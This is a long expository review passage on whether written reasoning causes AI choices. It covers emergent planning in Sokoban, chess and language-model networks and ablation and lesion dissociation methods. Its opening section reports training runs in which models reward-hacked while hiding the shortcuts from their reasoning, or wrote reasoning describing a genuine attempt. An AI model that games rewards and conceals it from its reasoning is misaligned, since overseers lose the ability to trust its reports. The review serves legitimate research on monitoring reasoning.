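Written reasoning can also omit what caused the choice because training has discouraged the model from mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes an example involving reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning.

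During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The 61% drop in hacking terms does not show how often the model disclosed its shortcuts, and it still mentioned nearly two thirds of them at the end of the run.

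A less direct penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on a model trained with a KL penalty, which discourages outputs from drifting far from the original model's. The model learned to hack while its chain of thought described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the model could keep its reasoning close to the original text and change only the solution.

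### Justification after the fact in people

People also give reasons that did not produce their choices, as Wason and Evans proposed for participants' explanations in the card task. The steered models' written reasoning similarly included made-up support for a tool call.

A language model, however, writes its reasoning before its answer, so text that begins as a justification can still change the answer, unlike a participant's explanation of a choice already made. Researchers can also tell that steering changed the model's answer by running the same model on the same prompt without steering, whereas they usually have to infer the cause of a person's choice.

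### A checklist for a given task

Because the results vary with both the model and the task, an experimenter should run these checks on the combination in question:

1. Compare the choices in thinking mode and direct mode, after making sure that no reasoning has leaked into the direct answers.
2. Probe the activity before reasoning and compare the score with that of a classifier that reads only the prompt. Use cases similar enough that the topic does not give away the choice.
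3. Stop the reasoning at several points, ask for the choice each time and note when it settles.
4. Replace the reasoning with filler of the same length, and separately with mistaken reasoning that does not state an answer.
5. Steer the activity before the reasoning begins, and stop steering once the model starts to write. Compare the effect with random pushes of the same size.
6. Find out whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. If it did, a reason that is missing from the text may still have influenced the choice.

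Deliberation probably determined the choice if the choice differs from the one made in direct mode, settles only as the reasoning proceeds, and changes with the content of the reasoning. The text is more likely a justification if the choice can be read from the model's internal state before the reasoning begins, more accurately than it can be predicted from the prompt alone, and stays the same when the reasoning is replaced with filler or with mistaken reasoning. If the choice stays the same with filler but changes with mistaken reasoning, as many answers about anachronisms did, the model could answer without deliberating, but the written reasoning could still change its answer.

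## Looking for planning inside a single trained network

When a model answers without first writing anything down, its layers must have either retrieved the answer or worked it out. A network might even plan within its layers. We can't tell from its training method whether it does, because the algorithm that adjusts the weights is different from the one the trained network runs to choose actions. A model-free training rule only makes rewarded actions more likely, but it could still produce a network that plans if planning earns more reward than simpler methods do.

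### A network that learns with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network received its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed, then output an action and an estimate of future reward. A model-free rule adjusted the network's weights using reward prediction errors.

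In the simplest task, the network chose repeatedly between left and right. Each side had its own chance of reward, which changed with every new problem, so a fixed preference didn't help. After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and gave it new problems. It tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this task. Because its weights could not change, this learning must have happened in its activity, using a second learning rule that the training rule had produced.

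The two rules also had different learning rates. In another task, the training rule's rate was 0.00005, while the rates inferred from the network's choices were orders of magnitude higher and rose when the payoffs became less stable.

The researchers then trained networks on a two-step task and froze their weights. In all eight training runs, the networks tended to switch their first choice after a rare transition that ended in a reward, as a planner does. The researchers analysed the prediction errors of one network. A model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in those errors, and a model-free algorithm for almost none.

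This does not prove that the networks planned. Akam and colleagues showed that a learner that only tracks which second stage is currently better can make similar choices. Wang's group checked the influence of several earlier trials, which rules out some simpler explanations but not necessarily this one. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, also describe the algorithm that emerges in such networks as unclear.

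Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues used simpler tasks to compare the computations themselves. They found that trained networks and the best possible learner for each task had a similar computational structure, meaning that one could approximately simulate the other.

Wang and colleagues propose that the brain works similarly, with dopamine training a recurrent network centred on the prefrontal cortex. Model-based control would then be partly a product of model-free learning instead of a competing system. This could explain why Daw and colleagues found model-based prediction errors in the ventral striatum, since the predictions would come from a network that had learned the structure of the task. The theory also implies that disrupting dopamine signals early in training would make model-based control harder to develop.

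### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on such puzzles without giving it a search procedure or a map of actions and consequences. Its memory has several layers, each a grid that corresponds to the board. The network updates this memory several times before each move, and each update is called a tick.

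With three layers and three ticks per move, the network solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps of model-free training, while a network designed to simulate possible futures solved 84%. When the researchers made their network stand still for up to ten steps before its first move, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra steps. In a later replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

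Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, including the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. By that standard, a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly would also count as planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the activity of a network with the same design as Guez's to find out how it chooses its moves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

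They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet these probes did far better than others given the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions. The network therefore seems to store its plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

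When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps. The routes grew from tick to tick. In one example, the network marked an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the network evaluates its plans. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists mainly of selected examples.

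The researchers also held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The predictions read from its memory became more accurate over these ticks, so the plan was improving before the player moved.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels that the network could solve by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it took the short route. To steer it towards the long route, they took the weights that a probe uses to recognise the prediction "never" and added them to the numbers stored for squares on the short route. They also added the probe's weights for the appropriate direction to the numbers stored where the long route began. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the player to walk in 200 levels and paths for pushing a box in another 200.

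| Layer changed | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The network clearly uses the information that the probes detect. However, the researchers added the "never" weights at every step, so the weights may have influenced individual moves as well as the original plan. In the examples they show, the plan read from the network also switched to the long route, which suggests that the weights did affect planning.

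The plans and the benefit of thinking time also developed together. Bush and colleagues tested the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps to think.

### Why the process resembles bidirectional search

A search can work forwards from the start, backwards from the goal, or in both directions until the two paths meet. Searching in both directions often takes less work because each path covers only part of the distance. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and extend several routes at the same time, so they describe its method as resembling parallelized bidirectional search.

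In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Certain parts of the network's memory, called path channels, hold future moves. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the information a planner's map needs. These connections extend a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target, one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so a different path can replace it.

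This is stronger evidence of planning than a high score or an accurate probe, because it explains how the network extends and corrects a route. It also means the network learned part of a model of its environment, even though its designers gave it no model and trained it with a model-free rule.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers. Unlike the Sokoban network, it was trained to imitate a planner, by matching the moves that Leela's search favours.

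The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They then ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activity for one square into its run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect on average.

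They also found a component in layer 12 that often carried information from this later destination back to the first one. Setting one number in this component to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, even though the network has about 1.5 million such numbers. A probe could identify the player's later move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. They selected difficult puzzles, many involving sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though how much it does so depends strongly on the position.

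### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activity at each of Leela's layers into a choice of move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final layer did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was working normally in these positions.

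In 87% of the puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced a winning move with a quiet one. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

The preference for safe play does not meet the definition of a habit, although this result looks like a habit overriding a plan. The preference responds to features of the position, and nobody has tested whether it persists when the value of the outcome changes. The result does show that two influences within one network can favour different moves, and that finding a planning mechanism is not enough to predict what the network will do.

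Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar conflict in a newer Leela network. In one position, White could win immediately by moving the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%. Disabling a feature that detected one of White's own pawns raised the probability to 91%. They traced the mistake to the network putting too much weight on defence.

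They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two favourite moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. The network therefore evaluates different moves in parallel, largely through separate pathways. These pathways need not look ahead, because many of the features describe the current board, for example which squares a rook defends. The pathways are also specific to particular moves, so they do not form separate habitual and deliberative systems.

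*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a higher skill setting makes more use of deeper attention layers, even though the weights stay the same. A difference between two settings may therefore reflect how much of the network contributes to a choice, without requiring two separate controllers.

### Plans and value signals in language models

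Language models learn to predict the next token, but they can also represent text further ahead. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model represented a goal before writing a line of a poem and used that goal to shape the words leading up to it. *ParaScopes* (2025) lists this work among the strongest evidence of planning in language models. Planning one line is a much narrower ability than working out the consequences of a series of actions.

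A written plan is weaker evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to play noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board. The model wrote sensible-looking plans, such as threatening a win that its opponent would have to block, and its moves were optimal. But it sometimes described the board incorrectly. In one case, it mentioned two noughts and one empty square when there was one nought and six empty squares. The paper concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through future positions.

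The opposite mismatch between training and computation also occurs, in that a network trained to predict text can contain signals like those of a model-free learner. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found such signals in Meta's Llama 3 70B. They gave it a simple two-step task in text, with the results of earlier trials in its input. A model-free learner that considered future rewards predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards, and far better than a rule of repeating past choices.

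The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a layer's activity into simpler features. One feature in layer 34 correlated with the reward prediction error of the simulated learner (r = 0.58). It also jumped when the rewards or the links between states changed unexpectedly.

To test whether this feature mattered, the researchers set it to zero before each choice. Llama earned less reward, and its choices became less like those of a model-free learner. Disabling the feature least related to the prediction error did not make its choices less like that learner's. When the researchers set the original feature to a strongly negative value, later layers also carried less information about prediction errors and action values.

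In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of a model-free learner in a grid. Disabling four features related to prediction errors made its predictions clearly worse, while disabling four unrelated features in the same layers had little effect.

In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a sequence of names produced by a random walk through a network of linked places and predicted the next name. Its features matched a successor representation (r = 0.62) better than they matched a simple record of which place led to which (r = 0.49). Disabling the feature most closely related to the successor representation's prediction error lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

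These interventions show that the features contribute to Llama's behaviour, but not that Llama carries out the exact model-free equation. The researchers fitted three models to its choices in the first task, but none of them was a planner, so the good fit does not rule out planning. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task and did not work out how Llama computes the signals. Still, Llama's developers had not designed it to contain a reward prediction error, and its weights did not change during the tasks.

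### When model-free learning makes thinking worthwhile

In the Sokoban and chess networks, any planning happens within the computation that chooses a move. In a language model, thinking can also be an action, in which the model writes a token that is not part of its answer. This action earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model, so it is not obvious why a model-free learning rule would reinforce it.

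*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) addresses this question by giving the learner a thought state in addition to the state of its environment. An ordinary action changes the environment and may earn a reward, while a thought action changes only the thought state. In a language model, the thought state would be the reasoning the model has written so far.

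Each thought state can bring out a different sub-policy, or way of acting. Thinking helps if it switches the learner to a better one. When rewards cannot be negative, an update that makes the policy as good as possible given its current values will choose a thought action only if:

γ × V(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Here s is the state of the environment, τ is the current thought state, and τ′ is the new one. V(s, τ′) is the value of following the learner's existing policy from the new thought state. Q(s, τ, a) is the value of taking action a without thinking first. The discount factor γ is below 1, so the delay from thinking reduces the value of what follows.

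Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best action without thinking is worth 0.1, and the learner already has a sub-policy worth 0.6 in another thought state. Switching to it is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the learner should think first. If it later learns to act equally well without switching, acting immediately is worth 0.6, which is more than 0.54, so it should stop thinking. Hanna and Corrado prove that a fully optimal policy never thinks in this setting, because thinking only delays the reward.

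They illustrate this with a corridor in which one sub-policy moves the learner away from the goal and the other moves it towards the goal. After one update, the learner switches to the better sub-policy before moving. After ten, it goes straight to the goal from anywhere without thinking. In this account, thinking improves the policy for the learner's current state by selecting an ability the learner already has, and does not require a search through future states.

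Hanna and Corrado also tested whether a language model's "thoughts" could have this effect. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate sums in the prompt. The intermediate sums raised every model's accuracy, for example from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% for Llama 2 7B. But the researchers supplied the sums, which were correct and left only the last addition to do. The experiment therefore shows that useful thoughts can lead to better answers, but not that the models would have produced those thoughts themselves.

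A second experiment let a network choose its own thoughts. The researchers first trained a network to go to one corner of a grid after the signal A and to the opposite corner after B. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. A network that could produce the signals itself learned the task much faster than one that could not. It produced A, went to the first corner, produced B and went to the second. Networks without the earlier training did not learn the task, whether or not they could produce the signals.

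### Why model-free training need not produce habits

"Model-free" can describe either how a network acquired its weights or how it chooses an action, and only the second is relevant to whether the action is a habit. The Sokoban network learned through model-free training but appears to plan. Llama learned to predict text, yet it computes something like a model-free learner's prediction errors. For the same reason, reward prediction errors in the brain do not show that the behaviour they help to train is habitual.

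A network that plans may not be fully goal-directed either. The Sokoban network can find a new route when the walls change, so it seems to use knowledge of its actions' consequences. But its input shows only the board. If its designers decided after training that boxes on targets were worthless, neither its input nor its frozen weights would reflect the change, and it would presumably keep planning routes to the targets. Its actions would then fail Dickinson's second criterion, which requires the outcome to be wanted when the action is chosen.

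The network that Wang and colleagues trained could respond to such a change more easily, because it received the latest reward as an input. To test either network for habits, an experimenter would need to change both the route to an outcome and the outcome's value, and make sure the network's input conveys each change.

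## Damaging one part and seeing whether the other survives

A planning mechanism may be a separate part of a brain or network, or it may share all its parts with the mechanism that produces habits. Researchers can find out which by damaging one part and testing both abilities. In animals, they make a lesion by destroying a small area of brain tissue. In a neural network, they ablate (disable) chosen components, for example by setting their output to zero.

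A single lesion is rarely enough to show that planning and habits depend on separate parts of the brain. If it impairs planning and spares habits, the brain may have a separate part for planning, or planning may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a lesion elsewhere that impairs habits and spares planning, which should not happen if planning is just easier to disrupt.

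Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients whose brain damage affected their reading in opposite ways. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists inferred that people have one route for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words. Such evidence is stronger than a brain scan, which shows only activity.

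### Two neighbouring areas of the rat's cortex

Dolan and Dayan find a strong case for separate parts in a 2003 experiment by Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau. Killcross and Coutureau injected a toxin into the prelimbic cortex of 11 rats and the infralimbic cortex of another 11. These are neighbouring areas near the front of the brain. They operated on 10 more rats without injecting any toxin. When they later examined the brains, they excluded five rats whose lesions were in the wrong place or on only one side.

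After the operation, each rat learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution, in two different-looking chambers. It earned about 500 rewards from one lever over 20 sessions and only 50 from the other over five. The same rat could therefore have a habit in one chamber and a goal-directed action in the other.

The researchers devalued one of the foods by letting the rat eat it freely for an hour. They then tested the rat on both levers without rewards, and two days later they repeated the procedure with the other food.

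| Rats | Lever that had earned 50 rewards | Lever that had earned 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No toxin | Pressed less for the devalued food | No clear difference |
| Prelimbic lesion | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Infralimbic lesion | Pressed less for the devalued food | Pressed less for the devalued food |

Rats without a prelimbic cortex acted from habit even after little training, while rats without an infralimbic cortex stayed goal-directed even after a lot. The three groups had learned to press at similar rates. All three turned down the food they had just eaten and visited the food tray less often, so the rats without a prelimbic cortex had noticed that the food had lost its value.

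Both lesions changed the same measurement, the drop in pressing after devaluation, but in opposite directions. A car's brake and accelerator also have opposite effects on its speed and can fail independently, yet the car has only one engine. Killcross and Coutureau doubted that the infralimbic cortex stores habits, and suggested instead that it suppresses goal-directed control, which lets habits stored deeper in the brain take over. The experiment therefore shows that two separate parts affect the balance between habits and goals, but not that each part is a controller.

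### Two parts of the striatum

The deeper structure they had in mind was the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose that became available only at intervals, a schedule that encourages habits. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to sucrose with lithium chloride. Of these, rats with an intact striatum kept pressing in the unrewarded test, while rats with dorsolateral lesions pressed less. Both groups had cut their sucrose consumption by a similar amount, so a stronger aversion in the lesioned rats could not explain the difference.

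A second experiment added rats with lesions in the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part. These rats kept pressing, as the intact rats did, so losing the habit depended on which part of the striatum was damaged.

However, this is only half of a double dissociation. The intact rats were already pressing out of habit, so there was no goal-directed pressing for a dorsomedial lesion to remove. For the other half, Dolan and Dayan cite experiments in which dorsomedial lesions made rats act out of habit unusually early in training.

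Yin and colleagues conclude that goal-directed control takes over when the habit system fails. But they lesioned the rats before training, so the rats may never have formed a habit. To test whether goal-directed control survives after a habit has formed, an experimenter has to disable the habit system after training. Dolan and Dayan cite such an experiment, in which temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex affected the expression of a habit.

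### Why the division in the brain is not clean

The timing of the damage also matters for goal-directed control. According to Dolan and Dayan, prelimbic lesions disrupt it if they are made before training but not after. Coutureau's group studied this in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* (Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues, 2009). If the rat needs the prelimbic cortex only while it learns what pressing the lever earns, that area cannot be where it works out each later choice.

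The wiring does not form two neatly separate circuits either. The prelimbic cortex connects to the dorsomedial striatum, and both support goal-directed action. The infralimbic cortex and the dorsolateral striatum both support habits, but anatomists know of no direct connection from the first to the second, so any influence between them is probably indirect. Researchers also disagree about which area of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex, which makes it hard to apply the result to people.

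Dopamine complicates the division further. In the standard account, it carries only reward prediction errors, which contain no information about which event follows which. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues tested this in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) by recording dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Their 14 rats first experienced pairs of neutral cues without reward, with cue A always followed by B and cue C by D.

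At first, every cue produced a burst of dopamine. As the pairings continued, the responses to B and D, which the rats could now predict, fell faster and further than the responses to A and C. The fall was slower in the dorsomedial striatum than in the nucleus accumbens. In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of the cues partway through a session. The responses to B and D returned at once, so the earlier decline was not just a loss of novelty.

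The rats then learned that B led to food and D did not. Dopamine now tracked errors in predicting the food, as the standard account predicts. The same areas therefore received signals about both reward and the links between events, which a planner needs for its map. The recordings alone do not show that the rats learned from these signals. Greenstreet and colleagues found a different signal, action prediction errors, in the tail of the striatum. So a drug that blocks dopamine throughout the brain could disturb several kinds of learning at once, even if each is stored separately.

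Costa and colleagues also found a single dissociation. In a final test, intact rats looked for food more during A than during C, although neither had ever come just before food. They had apparently combined "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". When the researchers switched off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, another area at the front of the brain, this preference disappeared, but the rats still responded more to B than to D. The area may be necessary for inference in particular, or inference may be harder than recalling what B led to. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation because it had no lesion with the opposite effect.

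### What an ablation table can rule out

Suppose a network correctly answers 90% of questions that have a practised response and 90% of questions that need planning. A researcher disables part A, restores it, and then disables part B.

| Part disabled | Familiar questions | Planning questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| A | 88% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 86% |

The two abilities cannot both depend on a single resource, such as the total number of working units, if having more of it never makes the network worse. If they did, whichever ablation left more of the resource would leave the network at least as good at both. But the network does better on familiar questions without A than without B (88% against 60%), and worse at planning (55% against 86%).

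This argument does not hold if one ablation is worse for both abilities. Suppose removing A had left 85% on familiar questions and 70% on planning, and removing B had left 20% and 45%. This looks like a double dissociation because each ablation spares a different ability more, but B may simply be a larger loss. Damage could impair planning more when it is mild and familiar responses more when it is severe. Bullinaria calls this pattern a resource artefact and warns that simulated networks produce it easily.

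### The same table from a network without modules

Even a double dissociation does not require a separate part for each ability. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed this with a simulated network that learned to map written words to their meanings. The network used the same components for concrete words, such as "table", and abstract words, such as "truth".

*Commentary on Thomas* explains how damage to a network could still affect concrete and abstract words differently. The network had feed-forward connections, which led from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which fed activity back so the network could settle on a meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words,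 and damaging the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a concrete word gets 4 units of support from the feed-forward connections and 8 from the recurrent ones, while an abstract word gets 8 and 4. Both total 12, so the network reads them equally well. Halving the feed-forward support leaves the concrete word with 10 and the abstract word with 8. Halving the recurrent support instead reverses those totals. If accuracy rises with total support, the result has the same pattern as the invented table, with concrete words in place of familiar questions and abstract words in place of planning. Yet every word used both sets of connections. A network could likewise rely more on one set of connections for familiar questions and more on another for planning while running a single process.

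Random damage to just one of the two sets of connections could also produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in another single-mechanism network to this variation. If a researcher damages a network in a thousand random ways, the effects will vary around an average, and a few at each extreme will look selective. The same can happen when psychologists search many patients for the two most striking cases.

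Bullinaria defends part of the traditional inference. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier found only single dissociations in networks whose units all contribute to every task, provided the networks were large enough. In a very small network, one unit can act as a module by itself. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mainly about terminology, because Plaut's two sets of connections did different jobs even though neither was reserved for one kind of word.

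But Bullinaria also obtained a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones by damaging a whole network of this kind. Frequent practice and following a general rule both protect a response against damage. This effect could mislead studies of habit, where the familiar questions are by definition the ones the network has practised most.

Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case needs to be judged together with other evidence. That seems right for habits and planning too. The rat lesion evidence is persuasive partly because researchers had already used behavioural experiments to identify two kinds of control and predict what losing each would look like.

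### Recall and reasoning in a language model

Researchers can disable part of a language model far more precisely than they can damage part of a brain, and they can restore the model afterwards. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for separate circuits for recalling facts and for reasoning. A circuit is a set of components, or connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a task.

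They compared activity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during the two kinds of task, then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that seemed specialised for one of them. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward network, and an attention head is one part of a layer's attention.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
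| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This has the form of a double dissociation, and the random ablations suggest that the amount of damage does not explain it. But the evidence is thin because there were only 30 questions of each kind, which makes each question worth 3.3 percentage points. A 15-point drop would be four or five questions, and a 2-point drop would be less than one.

The recall and reasoning questions also differed in where the model could find the answer. One recall question asked for the capital of France, which the model had to retrieve from its weights. Its reasoning counterpart stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in, so the answer was in the prompt. The ablations may therefore have separated memory from reading the prompt.

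The location of the two circuits is also unclear. Fartale and colleagues describe early layers as specialised for recall and later ones for reasoning. But among the layers they found to be consistently specialised, the reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and the recall layers included 17, 19 and 25. Their abstract refers to three families of models, but they describe experiments only on this model and leave the other families for future work.

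### Testing whether a circuit belongs to its task

A larger study gives reason to doubt that such circuits are specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components estimated to influence the answer most. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then disabled each circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task.

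Their measure of specificity compares two losses of accuracy:

specificity gap = drop from disabling the task's own circuit − average drop from disabling the other tasks' circuits

In the invented table, planning falls by 35 points without its own part and by 4 without the other, a gap of 31. Performance on familiar questions falls by 30 and 2 points respectively, a gap of 28. A gap near zero means that the task depends on its own part no more than on the other.

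Li and Subramani estimated influence with two methods and applied each to large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward networks) and to single neurons. The table always lists the two methods' results in the same order.

| Measure | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |

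With large components, disabling another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as disabling its own. For most tasks, though, disabling the task's own circuit did more harm than disabling random components of the same number and types. Researchers who used only random ablation as a control would have concluded that these circuits were important, and could have mistaken them for task-specific ones. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward networks. These may do general work that any task requires.

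Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but hardly any neurons recurred from one example to the next, so these circuits are a poor description of how the model does the task in general. The choice of method also had a large effect. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the circuits of large components that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

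The recall and reasoning study did test each circuit on the other task and found a difference, so these results do not directly refute it. By the same measure, its gaps were about 12 points for both abilities. But Fartale and colleagues chose components partly because their activity differed between the two tasks, which made them more likely to find a difference. They also did not test unrelated abilities, so their reasoning circuit might matter just as much for translating a sentence.

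### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

Researchers can also test a circuit by keeping it and disabling everything else. They call the circuit faithful if it still reproduces the network's behaviour. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full network, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) asked whether a high score implies a single mechanism. They looked for a circuit in a Llama model using examples of two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object was in which box. They first used examples of each task alone, then an equal mixture.

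| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task did not work for the other, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. The circuit found from the mixture worked for both. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for objects and 2% in neither. It was mostly a combination of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its scores. A researcher who collects varied planning questions and finds one faithful "deliberation circuit" may also have combined separate mechanisms.

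Tests can also suggest two kinds of control where there is only one. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed only in features such as wording or the number of items. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 neither did. One circuit scored 0.93 on questions about the first object in a list but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If small changes to one task can determine whether a circuit works, finding different circuits for a familiar question and a planning question is weak evidence of two kinds of control.

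### Language and arithmetic

In October 2026, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano addressed part of this problem in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by varying the form of the questions separately from the ability they required. The division between language and arithmetic has a precedent in people, since some patients with severe grammatical impairments can still do arithmetic. The researchers gave five language models ten tasks. Some required calculating, with the sum written in digits or in words. Others used the same sums but required the model only to spell them out. The language tasks included choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject.

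Sums in digits and sums in words produced similar circuits, but calculating a sum and spelling it out produced different ones. The circuit therefore depended more on the ability required than on the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic circuits generally did poorly on the language tasks, and vice versa. Even when two tasks both involved working out structure, one in a sum and one in a sentence, the circuit for one did not work for the other.

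The separation was incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out sums could also calculate reasonably well, although less so when the researchers used the smallest circuit that could still spell them out. They also caution that circuits that share few connections can still depend on a few important shared ones.

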